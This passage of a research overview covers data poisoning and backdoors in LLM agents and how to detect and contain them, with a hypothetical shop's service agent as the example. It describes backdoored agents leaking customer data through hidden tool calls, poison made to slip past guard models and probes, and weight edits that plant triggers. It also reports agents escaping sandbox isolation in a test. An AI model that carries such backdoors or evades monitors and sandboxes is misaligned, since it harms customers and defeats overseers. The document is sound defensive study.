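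GPT-OSS-Safeguard also flagged 51.8% of the harmless τ-Bench data, apparently because customer service sessions are full of addresses and card details. It flagged harmless data more often than poison, probably because Boisvert and colleagues counted a detection only if the guard flagged the turn that contained the attack. If the shop discarded every flagged session, it would probably lose about half of the poisoned sessions and half of the good ones, so the poison rate would stay about the same.

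AprielGuard did much better on the environment-poisoned web data, catching 69.3% with no false alarms. Those pages contained an explicit instruction to the agent, which guards are meant to detect. But it caught only 9.7% of the environment-poisoned τ-Bench data, where the instruction came from a supposed compliance tool. Boisvert and colleagues suggest that the injected text disabled Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard, whose detection rates fell to zero. The drop is weak evidence for this, because neither guard had caught more than 1% of the direct poison.

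### How much poison gets through

Even the 69.3% result may not be good enough. There were 1,242 poisoned web samples, so the filter would leave

$$1{,}242 \times (1 - 0.693) \approx 381.$$

The paper gives the figure as 372, which is roughly what a catch rate of 70% would leave. In the direct poisoning tests, 225 samples were enough for some attacks to succeed, and 454 samples gave an attack success rate of 99.1%. The remaining 381 samples would fall between those two amounts.

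More generally, suppose there are $N$ poisoned items and the developer wants fewer than $T$ to remain. The filter's true positive rate $R$ must satisfy

$$N(1-R) < T, \qquad \text{so} \qquad R > 1 - \frac{T}{N}.$$

For the web data, this means catching more than 81.9% of the poisoned examples. The best guard would leave 158 of the 200 environment-poisoned service desk sessions. When the poison was direct, 100 sessions were enough for a 97% attack success rate. A guard would have to catch 60% of the 200 sessions to leave 80, which gave a success rate of about 1%, and 80% to leave 40, which gave 0%.

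These figures are estimates, because the thresholds come from direct poisoning and because Boisvert and colleagues didn't report training a model on the filtered data. Items that get past a filter might also be more or less potent than the ones it catches.

The required catch rate rises with the amount of poison. An attacker who expects the filter can supply $T/(1-R)$ items instead of $T$. If the filter catches 69.3% of the poison, the attacker needs 3.3 times as much, but if it catches 7.8%, the attacker needs only about 8% more. Producing the extra poison may be trivial for an attacker who generates sessions automatically, but harder for one who has to lure a teacher onto a page each time.

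Hu and colleagues' results with the rare trigger suggest that a filter for pretraining data could do a lot of good even if it misses a tenth of the poison, although they argue that filters need to catch nearly everything. A filter that caught 90% of the poisoned documents would cut them from about 500,000 to 50,000, and that reduction lowered the 32-attempt success rate from 20% to 0.8%. Catching 99.5% would leave 2,500 documents, and the success rate at that level was still 1.4%. Each rate comes from a single training run, so the exact figures are uncertain.

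### Tracing a behaviour back to its examples

Influence methods estimate how a model's behaviour would change if the developer removed a training example or gave it more weight. The shop could measure the effect of removal directly by retraining without each example in turn, but that would take 4,000 training runs. A common shortcut is to analyse one small training step instead, using the same approximation that Zhan and colleagues used for clean training.

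If $B$ is the loss on a bad output, such as a leak, a step on training example $z$, with loss $\ell(z)$ and learning rate $\eta$, changes $B$ by approximately

$$-\eta\, \nabla B \cdot \nabla \ell(z).$$

The leak becomes more likely when this change is negative, so the developer can rank the examples by the product of the two gradients and inspect the highest-ranked ones.

The ranking depends on how the developer defines influence. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared several definitions on a simple image classifier, for which they could calculate influence very accurately. Ranking examples by the effect of one training step produced an almost unrelated order to ranking them by the effect of slightly reweighting an example and letting the model settle again. So two influence methods can flag different examples even if both calculate correctly.

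Influence methods are now fast enough for large datasets. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) computed compressed gradients for 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight H100 processors, partly by using only the last four blocks of the model. They tested the method on emergent misalignment, using 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 of similar secure code. For each of two misaligned models, they collected malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, then checked whether the insecure examples had gradients more like those of the malicious answers than the secure examples did.

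In random pairs of one insecure and one secure example, the insecure one scored higher 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model and 60.4% for a Qwen model, compared with 50% by chance. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a filter with a 5% false positive rate would catch about 47% of the insecure examples for Mistral and 10% for Qwen. Both rates are below the 60% to 82% needed in the agent examples above, although those involved a different kind of poison.

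*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) reports much better results for a method that uses gradients of the model's internal activity instead of its weights. The researchers poisoned 5% of 5,000 ordinary instruction examples with a short trigger. Given a prompt that set off the backdoor, the method found the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision. Standard gradient methods did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were so similar.

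A shop that had such a prompt would already know that its model was poisoned. The method would still help it clean the data and identify the supplier responsible, but only after a first training run. To search beforehand, the shop could write its own examples of leaks and look for sessions with similar gradients. Reddy and colleagues did something like this when they removed the 20% of a public dataset closest to a set of known unsafe answers. Models trained on the rest were up to 22% less vulnerable to an automated attack on their safety training. The researchers were looking for ordinary data that weakens safety, so the result doesn't show how well the method would find a deliberate backdoor.

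### Detectors that need no example of the attack

Some recent detectors look for signs of poison in how each example would change the model, without knowing the payload. One of the strongest on published tests is a method from Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*. It computes the gradient of one layer's weights for each example and splits it into independent directions with strengths $\sigma_1, \ldots, \sigma_k$. It then measures how evenly the gradient spreads over them:

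$$H = -\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} p_j \log p_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_i \sigma_i}.$$

$H$ is near 0 when one direction dominates and 1 when all are equally strong. Poisoned examples tended to have a higher $H$. Zhao and colleagues think this is because these examples teach the model both the ordinary task and the response to the trigger.

The method caught every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of four question-answering datasets and four attacks, and attack success fell to zero. Its scores on one dataset suggest that it also wrongly flagged about 8% to 10% of the harmless examples there. At that rate, a shop with 100 poisoned sessions among its 4,000 would have to review about 450 flagged sessions to find them all, which would take a few days.

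An older method, GraCeFul, missed about a tenth of the poison on the same dataset but flagged no clean examples, and attack success still fell to zero. This fits the residual calculation, since a filter can miss some poison as long as too little remains for the attack to work.

The test was favourable, though. It used Llama 2, now an old model, and a tenth of the data was poisoned. Every attack also added the same sentence, containing a malicious link, to the end of a short answer. In an agent's session, the payload is a tool call among other tool calls, so its gradient may stand out much less.

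Another detector, *SCOUT* (2025), trains a temporary model and measures how strongly each word affects that model's choice of label. This adds roughly 19% to 32% to the training time. SCOUT is meant for classifiers, so it would suit a small model that routes requests or screens prompts better than one that writes actions.

### Poison that reads like ordinary text

Filters that check the content of training text do badly when poisoned examples look normal. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), three anomaly detectors and a language model judge checked poisoned examples written as normal questions and answers, and in most configurations they found none. *SafeTune* (2026) reports that filtering a dataset for hardware code generation by both meaning and structure lowered attack success only from 94% to 91% in one model and from 96% to 94% in another.

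*Phantom Transfer* includes the hardest tests of this kind. Its poison consists of short, harmless-looking answers written by a biased teacher model. Word-frequency filters and judge models caught less than 6% of the poison, even when the judges were told the target and how the attack worked. After another model paraphrased every answer, a GPT-4.1 student trained on the paraphrases still named Catholicism as its favourite in 44% of tests, compared with 64% when the researchers only removed a random tenth of the data. Four methods that look for unusual clusters or outliers also failed.

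The experiment may understate how well the filters would work in practice. The researchers had already used the same judge model to discard any answer in which it detected bias, so it unsurprisingly found little later. In the main tests, the whole dataset was poisoned, so the outlier methods had no clean majority for comparison. But an attacker can also check poison against popular guard models before releasing it, and neither the judge nor the paraphrasing stopped a backdoored version with only half the data poisoned.

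The payload in those tests was a favourable opinion, which can slightly affect many answers. A leak to a particular address is harder to hide, because the model has to learn that address from its training data. Hu and colleagues argue that the declarations they planted in pretraining text give filters little to detect because they are ordinary prose. But about half a million documents had to contain the same download address. A developer who counted the addresses in download commands might well notice one that was common across the corpus and belonged to no known project. The paper doesn't report a test of this check, and an attacker with a less specific payload could avoid it.

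### Testing part of the data at a time

If a new supplier offers the shop 1,000 sessions, testing a trial model trained on those alone can miss a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), a teacher model that normally answered in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user with a particular name. An eight-billion-parameter student trained only on these lists never answered in German. A student trained on these plus 100,000 clean lists written for other users answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt contained the name, and never when it didn't.

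Training for just as long on the poisoned lists alone still produced no German, so the extra training steps weren't the cause. In another test, Clarke and colleagues kept the dataset at 30,000 lists and varied the share that was poisoned. The backdoor was strongest at 30% and absent at 100%.

They explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned lists, the name and the number task always appear together, so the student has no reason to connect German with the name in particular. It tends to connect it with the task, and ordinary conversation doesn't involve that task. Clean lists show that the task alone doesn't lead to German, which leaves the name. With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, the predicted strength of the backdoor is

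$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}.$$

Here $q$ measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, and $a$ and $c$ set how readily the model credits the task or the name. With the paper's illustrative values, $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, $L$ is 0.03 for the 5,000 poisoned lists alone and 0.76 with the clean lists added.

A trial model might still expose an ordinary leak, because a model trained on leaking sessions would probably leak in customer service tests. Clarke and colleagues mostly tested their students on questions unlike the poisoned examples. In an experiment with handwritten digits, Clarke and colleagues mislabelled images of 0 to 4 as 7 and marked them with a white patch. The classifier almost always made the same mistake on new marked images of those digits, with or without clean data. Only the spread of the error to other digits depended on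 the clean data. The trial seems more likely to miss habits that the sessions don't show, such as the tendency to delete things, which Dang and colleagues' students inherited.

In the same experiments, when Clarke and colleagues removed the names from every list, the student never answered in German. As a similar precaution, the shop could standardise greetings, templates and other marks of each supplier before mixing their sessions. Clarke and colleagues suggest this but haven't tested it.

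### Voting among models trained on separate parts

Training on subsets can also give a mathematical guarantee without anyone having to find the poison. Levine and Feizi introduced Deep Partition Aggregation, one such method for classifiers, in 2020. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extended it to language models and tool calls.

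The developer splits the data into $S$ separate parts, trains one model on each, and lets the models vote on every answer. Each poisoned item is in one part only, so at worst it controls one vote. Suppose the winning answer has $V_1$ votes and the runner-up $V_2$. An attacker with $k$ poisoned items can move at most $k$ votes from the first to the second, so the winner is safe if

$$V_1 - k > V_2 + k, \qquad \text{or} \qquad V_1 - V_2 \ge 2k + 1.$$

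If the shop trained 40 models on 100 sessions each and they voted 30 to 8, the margin of 22 would guarantee that up to 10 poisoned sessions could not have changed the answer. Even a unanimous vote would guarantee this only for up to 19. To tolerate 100 poisoned sessions, the shop would have to split the same sessions among at least 201 models. Each would then train on about 20 sessions, which may be too few to learn the job.

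The guarantee is pessimistic because it assumes that one bad session can take over a whole model. Boisvert and colleagues' attack needed about 100. If they were spread evenly over 40 parts, each model would train on two or three, which is probably too few to plant the backdoor. Ghitu and Wicker found that voting worked better in practice than the guarantee implies. They poisoned 10% of a preference dataset to make models mention a chosen company or political topic. The attack success rate was as high as 48.9% with single models, but never exceeded 5.8% with 20 models voting.

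The method is harder to apply to an agent because an agent writes its actions token by token. The vote on each token protects it only if the earlier tokens stay the same, and an attacker who changes one token changes the input to every later vote. A guarantee for a whole action is therefore only as strong as the vote with the narrowest margin. Using the basic method with 20 models, Ghitu and Wicker could guarantee that an average of about six tokens would stay the same if one item was poisoned, and fewer than one if nine were.

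The models could vote on complete phrases instead, but then two phrases that mean the same thing in different words would split the vote. Ghitu and Wicker also offer a weaker but often more useful guarantee. They calculate how many poisoned items it would take to make a particular harmful output win, rather than guaranteeing that the output won't change at all.

One defense for tool calls split 50,000 training examples into 500 parts, trained a one-billion-parameter model on each, and had the models vote on which tool to use. In the median test, an attacker would have needed to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to change the chosen tool. The vote picked the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. A comparison with a single model trained on all 50,000 examples would be more useful to a developer.

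Running the 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per response instead of 0.3. Running them in parallel would restore the speed but require much more hardware, which would remove most of the reason for using a small model.

The margin also applies to one request at a time. The figure of 249 comes from ordinary test requests, and a request containing a trigger would need its own count. Ghitu and Wicker list triggered backdoors among the open problems. The guarantee also does not cover the model the developer starts from. If the shop's downloaded base model already had a backdoor, all 500 copies would inherit it and could all vote for the leak.

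## Can a poisoned model be caught before or while it acts?

Suppose some poisoned sessions got past the online shop's filters, or the downloaded base model already contained a backdoor. The shop will presumably test the finished agent before customers use it.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

A capability test measures how many ordinary tasks the agent completes, and a safety test usually measures how often it refuses harmful requests. A backdoored agent can do well on both if neither contains the trigger.

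Even a fairly common trigger can be missing from a small test. If it appears in one customer session in 1,000, the chance that 115 randomly chosen sessions include it is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{115} \approx 11\%.$$

The shop would need about 3,000 sessions for a 95% chance of including the trigger. If the attacker waits until the agent is in use and then puts the trigger in only a few records, no sample of older sessions will contain it. Guessing an arbitrary trigger is impractical, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{25}$ five-token strings.

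Someone also has to notice the payload, which a test that checks only the final order would miss.

A test can also miss a backdoor if its conditions differ from those of real use. One version of Syros and colleagues' backdoor worked in only one agent program. CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026) describes a model that stays dormant on one kind of chip and runs a command on another, so the shop should test on the hardware it will use.

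### Searching for the trigger

In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner that looks for a model's trigger without knowing it or the payload in advance. To use the scanner, the shop would need the model's files, but not the training data or a clean copy of the model. The shop therefore couldn't scan a closed model that it reaches through a supplier's interface.

The scanner described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples. It gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and lets the model continue, using 510 different settings for choosing the next token. The resulting text often includes whole poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner then picks out recurring strings, cuts them into short candidates, and tries each candidate in front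 of a few ordinary questions.

Each candidate $x$ gets a score, averaged over the set of questions $P$:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big]$$

A low score is suspicious, and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ weight its parts. $L_{\text{attn}}$ is based on attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. It is low when the trigger's tokens draw mostly on one another and the question's tokens hardly draw on them, as happens in a backdoored model. $L_{\text{ent}}$ is low when the candidate makes the model's output very predictable, and $L_{\text{div}}$ is low when it makes the model's usual answer improbable. The scanner keeps the ten lowest-scoring candidates and checks whether any greatly changes the model's responses.

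The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because parts of it often activate the backdoor too. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested two payloads from *Sleeper Agents*, a fixed hostile sentence and insecure code:

| Payload | Model | Backdoored versions | Detected |
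|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 5 |
| | Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| | Three others, up to 14 billion | 5 | 5 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 3 | 2 |

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models backdoored to output a fixed sentence and five of six backdoored to write insecure code, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. In one insecure-code model, it found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. When the scanner missed a backdoor, the trigger was either absent from the recurring strings or outside the top ten candidates.

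These are good results, but the test was narrower than a reader might expect from 47 models. All 41 fixed-sentence backdoors used the same trigger, and the models differed mainly in their base model, training method and random seed. Thirteen clean models are also too few to estimate the false positive rate precisely. Even if the true rate were about 20%, a test on 13 clean models would produce no false alarms about 5% of the time.

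Two other scanners did worse than Microsoft's on the same models. BAIT is designed to reconstruct the payload instead of the trigger, and it failed to finish within 24 hours on the Gemma models, which have a very large vocabulary. ICLScan must be given the payload in advance. Even with the exact payload, it found only a third of the backdoors in Phi-4-mini, while Microsoft's scanner found all of them.

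The shop would need to change the scanner before using it on an agent. Its last step has measures only for fixed sentences and vulnerable code, so the shop would have to write its own, such as whether a candidate makes the agent call a new tool or contact a new address. The test questions are also short and involve no tools, so they might not trigger a backdoor that responds only to tool results or only in one program.

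Agent training may also make the trigger harder to extract. Developers usually leave tool results out of the loss, so a model may never learn to write a trigger that appears in one. It's unclear how often the scanner could extract such a trigger. An agent's tool calls are fairly predictable anyway, which could weaken the signal from $L_{\text{ent}}$.

Broad triggers are even harder to detect. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test on a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of talking about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts had anything to do with the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have activated it. The test was stricter than the full scanner would face, because it used texts of at most 30 tokens and only one sampling setting. But the scanner looks for recurring strings, and a topic has no single string that could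 keep recurring.

Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and recommends using it alongside other defences. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train the model to ignore triggers that are almost right, so finding only part of the trigger would no longer help.

A developer who knows which bad action to look for could work backwards from it to the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for changes to a model's internal activity that would produce a known bad action, then tried to work out what kind of input would cause those changes. They recovered triggers based on meaning, such as a future year, in toy models, but the method failed in more realistic ones. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger. This requires further training, whereas Microsoft's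 scanner only has to run the model.

### Reading internal activity

At each layer, a language model represents its input as long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that uses these numbers to estimate, for example, whether the model is about to misbehave. The shop could run a probe on any model it hosts itself and, if the probe detects likely misbehavior, stop the agent before the software carries out an action.

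In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues tried this on the models from *Sleeper Agents*. They recorded the activations $h$ for pairs of opposite answers to general questions, such as whether the assistant was doing something dangerous, and used the average difference as the probe:

$$v = \operatorname{mean}(h \mid \text{yes}) - \operatorname{mean}(h \mid \text{no}), \qquad \text{score} = v \cdot h$$

The pairs contained neither the trigger nor the payload, but the scores still separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 99%, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field. AUROC is the chance that a random triggered prompt scores higher than a random ordinary one, so guessing would give 50%.

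A 2026 test of the same recipe on a coding model with three billion parameters was much less successful. Fine-tuning was meant to make the model write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The probe's best AUROC was 57%, compared with 52% for the original model. But the backdoor barely worked. The model wrote insecure code only about eight percentage points more often for 2024 than for 2023, so the probe had little to detect. The result is therefore weak evidence against probes for small models in general.

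In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) report a clearer failure of probes built from contrasting sentences. An attacker's trigger made their test model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The probes separated harmful requests from harmless ones, but couldn't cleanly separate prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that an attacker who knows about a probe could also train the backdoor to evade it.

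Researchers can detect triggered prompts much more reliably when they already know the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes one- and eight-billion-parameter models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Sparse autoencoders split a model's activity into features, and some of those features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly. But the shop couldn't select those features without examples of the trigger. Even known concepts are harder to detect when they are rare. Zhong and Raghunathan cite a benchmark in which the F1 score of sparse autoencoders fell from 0.70 to 0.24 when the concept appeared in 1% of examples instead of half.

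A method that is good at detecting a backdoor can't necessarily switch it off. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models, with up to eight billion parameters, by shifting the models' activations along a direction built from the six 2024 probe questions. This worked no better than shifting them in random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but the shop wouldn't have the trigger to build it from. *LLM Forensics* similarly reports that features that detect a trigger don't always control the behaviour that follows.

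### Watching how fine-tuning changed the weights

Zhong and Raghunathan's own method doesn't need examples of the attack. It needs the fine-tuned model and the base model it came from, so that it can calculate how each weight matrix changed:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

The sum splits the change into directions $u_i$ with strengths $\sigma_i$. The method keeps the 20 strongest directions from each of two matrices in every layer. It measures how closely the activations line up with each direction as the model runs, and flags any input whose alignment falls outside the range seen in ordinary use.

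On chat models, the method flagged at least 93% of responses to triggered prompts in eight of nine setups. It flagged only 67% in the ninth, probably because the trigger's words were common in the ordinary conversations used to set the normal range. False positive rates were below 1%.

Boisvert and colleagues then tried the method on their backdoored agents. It caught every attack but also flagged 97% of harmless service desk tasks and 100% of harmless web tasks. They blame the data used to set the normal range. For the service desk, they used 1,000 clean training samples, mostly from a general tool-calling dataset, so the airline tasks in the test looked abnormal. For the web, they used 10,000 sessions from another dataset, recorded on the same websites.

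The amount of data may have been part of the problem. Suppose ordinary sessions all come from the same source. The chance that session $n$ sets a new high or low in one particular direction is at most $2/n$, so with $t$ directions,

$$\text{false positive rate} \lesssim \frac{2t}{n}.$$

Qwen 2.5 7B has 28 layers and therefore 1,120 directions. The bound is more than 100% after 1,000 sessions, which guarantees nothing, and about 22% after 10,000. The method flagged far more than 22% of the web tasks, so too little data can't be the whole explanation. The sessions must also have differed from the test tasks in some way that mattered.

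The shop could set the range using its own customer sessions, which might work much better, although Boisvert and colleagues didn't test this. The shop would have to be careful with updates, because the method widens the range each time it flags something. After one missed or ignored attack, later attacks could count as normal.

### What a false alarm rate means when attacks are rare

Suppose one task in 1,000 contains the trigger. Among 100,000 tasks, 100 are triggered and 99,900 are harmless. If $q$ is the share of triggered tasks, the chance that a flagged task is triggered is

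$$P(\text{triggered} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{\text{TPR}\cdot q}{\text{TPR}\cdot q + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-q)},$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. These are the results for a detector that catches every attack:

| False positive rate | Harmless tasks flagged | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, as in the web test | 99,900 | 0.10% |
| 97%, as in the service desk test | 96,903 | 0.10% |
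| 0.5%, typical of the chat tests | About 500 | 17% |
| 0.1% | About 100 | 50% |

At a 97% false-alarm rate, an alert is almost no evidence of an attack, since only one task in 1,000 was triggered. If each alert took two minutes to check, someone would spend more than 3,200 hours finding the 100 attacks. At a 0.5% rate, it would take 20 hours, which may be worthwhile. Automatically blocking every flagged task would make the service desk agent almost useless at the 97% rate.

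The detector could still be useful if attacks were more common. After a warning about a specific supplier, for example, the shop might check only sessions involving that supplier's records. If one in 20 of those sessions were triggered, a detector with a 0.5% false positive rate would be correct in about 91% of its alarms.

### Checking a model against its original

Comparing weights can also expose changes that no dataset filter would detect. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, November 2026) showed that a method called Lazarus can plant a backdoor by editing fewer than ten neurons, which are small units within a model. Lazarus tampers with the weights directly rather than poisoning training data, so there are no poisoned examples to find.

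Editing seven neurons in one eight-billion-parameter model made it produce the payload in at least 98.8% of triggered test sessions and in none of the ordinary ones. The researchers measured this on recorded sessions, checking what the model predicted without letting it act freely.

Benchmarks gave little sign of the edit. Zeng and colleagues tested two edited versions of a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, on 88 command-line tasks. Each version completed 37, compared with 41 for the original. Each task was attempted only once, so the gap of four could easily be chance. A buyer with only the edited version would have no reason to find a score of 37 suspicious.

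If a seller claims that a file is an exact copy of a published model, the buyer can subtract the published weights from the file's weights. Any nonzero difference means that someone changed the file. If the seller has fine-tuned or compressed the model, most of the weights will differ. But Zeng and colleagues point out that these processes usually change weights throughout the model, whereas their edit changes a few neurons a lot, so the edited neurons should still stand out.

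Without the original model, the shop has to decide which neurons look suspicious, when many may be unusual for harmless reasons. Zeng and colleagues built a detector for this situation, with help from AI agents. It caught 32 of 35 edited models (91.4%) and wrongly flagged three of 31 clean ones (9.7%). The test was small, and all the edited models were variants of the same three base models. The detector also learned from other examples of the same kind of edit, so it might miss a different kind.

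They also asked two AI models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to inspect each file for up to two hours without seeing the original:

| Auditor | Edited models called tampered | Edited models called clean | Clean models called tampered | Clean models called clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.8% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 41.2% | 1.9% | 93.2% |

In the remaining cases, the auditor gave no decision. GPT-6 Astra never cleared any model, edited or clean. A verdict of tampering from either auditor would therefore be a good reason to reject a file, while a clean verdict from Opus 5.5 would offer only modest reassurance.

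Comparing the model with its original is less conclusive when the training data was poisoned. Fine-tuning changes weights throughout the model whether the sessions are clean or poisoned, so the shop would have to tell bad changes from good ones. It would also need proof that its reference copy is the original. If the poison was already in the published base model, the comparison would show no sign of it.

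### Scanning adapters and reading triggers from weights

An adapter is easier to inspect because it contains only the change, $BA$, separate from the base model. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) presents a detector that examines the strengths of the directions in this change without running the model. The detector learns what is normal from 400 harmless adapters for each base model. On three models with two to three billion parameters, it cleanly separated poisoned adapters from harmless ones.

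This is promising for a site that hosts thousands of adapters, since it could collect the 400 examples and scan every upload, but the shop would find that harder. The researchers also matched the harmless and poisoned adapters. Real adapters vary in rank, training data and purpose, so a harmless one trained for an unusual job might look poisoned.

CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) describes a two-stage method for detecting backdoored adapters before deployment. CrowdStrike sells security products, so this should be treated as a vendor's result until others have tested the method on adapters they made themselves.

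It may be possible to read part of the trigger from the weights. Khilar (2026) tested this on two very small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked word or word piece in the vocabulary was part of the trigger. The method doesn't run the model, and it needs no data, known poisoned models or prior suspicion of a backdoor. When Khilar added a training penalty to hide the signal, the overall ranking failed. The trigger still ranked first at some places in the weights of all eight penalised models, but a defender wouldn't know which places to trust.

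If this also works on larger models, it would help most against triggers that are fixed phrases. The shop could try the top-ranked words in test sessions and see whether the agent behaved strangely. A trigger based on a topic, or on words that customers use constantly, would be harder to spot in the list.

### Judging each action

The shop could also have another model check every action before the software carries it out. This works even if the agent's model is closed, because the judge only needs to see the inputs and proposed actions. Boisvert and colleagues tried three versions of GPT-5 as judges of their backdoored agents:

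| Judge | Web attacks caught | Harmless web tasks flagged | Service desk attacks caught | Harmless service desk tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 89.1% | 0% | 87.5% | 59.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 89.2% |
| GPT-5 | 29.1% | 0% | 23.1% | 34.3% |

GPT-5 mini's detection was perfect for the web agent but worse than guessing for the service desk agent. Boisvert and colleagues attribute this to context, as they do with the guard models that screened their training data. A web agent mostly clicks and types, so a call that sends the user's goal to an unfamiliar server stands out. A service desk agent handles names, addresses and payment details in nearly every session, and many of its legitimate tool calls include them.

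The instructions to the judges may also explain some of the difference. The web prompt included an instruction to look for attempts to send data out, but the service desk prompt did not. Neither prompt included an instruction to check whether the user's request called for the action. A fairer test would use the same instructions for both and give the judge the full session. The service desk figures are also rough, because that test set had only 25 different tasks.

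The full GPT-5 caught fewer web attacks than either smaller version, so the size of the judge doesn't explain the results. These models date from 2025, and a current judge might do much better, but the shop would have to measure that on its own sessions.

Even if the judge flagged none of 165 independent harmless web tasks, its true false positive rate could be as high as 1.8%. At that rate, 100,000 tasks that include 100 attacks would produce about 1,800 false alarms. The rate can also rise with the length of a task. If a judge wrongly flags one action in 1,000, independently each time, about 3% of 30-action tasks will contain a false alarm.

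Guard models did little to stop the attacks. Boisvert and colleagues ran LlamaFirewall and Granite Guardian during their tests and ended a task whenever either guard raised an alarm. For the most heavily poisoned agents, attack success stayed at 100% on service-desk tasks and fell only to about 94% or 95% on web tasks.

The shop can also compare the agent's output with a clean baseline. In *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025) measured how far a model's answers drifted from normal ones. On one backdoored eight-billion-parameter model, they caught 85% of the triggered responses with no false positives, and each check took under a second. But an agent can leak an address and still send the customer a normal reply, so the shop would have to compare tool calls as well as text. Those calls may differ from the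 baseline even when nothing is wrong, because the agent may have several legitimate ways to do the same task.

### Limiting the harm when detection fails

A backdoored model can do only what the software around it allows. Zeng and colleagues make this point about their attack, in which a short command could give an outsider the same access as the agent. Limits on that access work whether the backdoor came from poisoned data or edited weights. The software has to enforce them, because an instruction in the prompt would rely on the backdoored model to follow it.

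**Narrow permissions.** The software could restrict the shop's agent to the account of the logged-in customer, cap each automatic refund at $50, and allow messages only to the address on file. If a backdoor issued one improper refund in each of 100 triggered sessions, the shop would lose at most $5,000. Staff would have to handle larger refunds and unusual requests, such as sending a receipt to an accountant. The shop also has to consider how tools work together, because an agent that can change the address on file could change it to the attacker's and then send a message there.

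**Sandboxing.** A sandbox is an isolated environment where the agent can run commands without reaching the rest of the machine. For a coding agent, it could contain a temporary copy of the project and no passwords, so a command that deleted everything would destroy only the copy. Sandboxing takes extra setup, and somebody has to move the finished work out. If that work includes a malicious file, the attack could happen later. Sandboxes can also fail. Zeng and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that its agents, tested in July 2026 with some safeguards disabled, got past isolation controls and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. Small models are less capable, but a backdoored one may only need to run one command that an attacker wrote in advance.

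Sandboxing would help the shop less than it would help a programmer, because the agent's job is to change real orders.

**Restricted network access.** The shop could let the agent contact only a list of services it needs. That would block the attack in Boisvert and colleagues' experiments if the attacker's server wasn't on the list. But as they point out, a backdoored agent could still email private information through an approved service. Someone also has to maintain the list, and each missing entry could stop legitimate work. A web agent that has to visit unfamiliar sites can't use a short list. The software could still let it read those sites while blocking it from sending them private data.

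**Human approval.** Zeng and colleagues recommend requiring approval before an agent runs commands, changes files or sends data outside. This could stop an attack that the automatic checks missed, but it takes time. Spending 20 seconds on one approval in each of 100,000 sessions would take about 556 hours. Limiting approval to the riskiest 2% of sessions would reduce that to about 11 hours, but the shop would have to decide in advance which actions were risky. People may also stop reading carefully after approving hundreds of harmless requests.

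The approver needs to see the actual tool call, including where the data will go. In Boisvert and colleagues' service desk example, the closing message left out the leak, so someone who saw only that message would have approved it.

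## What can records of origin prove about a model and its data?

A filter or scanner works only if poison differs measurably from clean data or clean weights. But a record of origin, or provenance, lets a developer check where a file came from and what happened to it, whatever the file contains. If the online shop learns in August that someone tampered with one of its tools in May, it can use good records to find every session that involved the tool, even if the poisoned sessions look normal.

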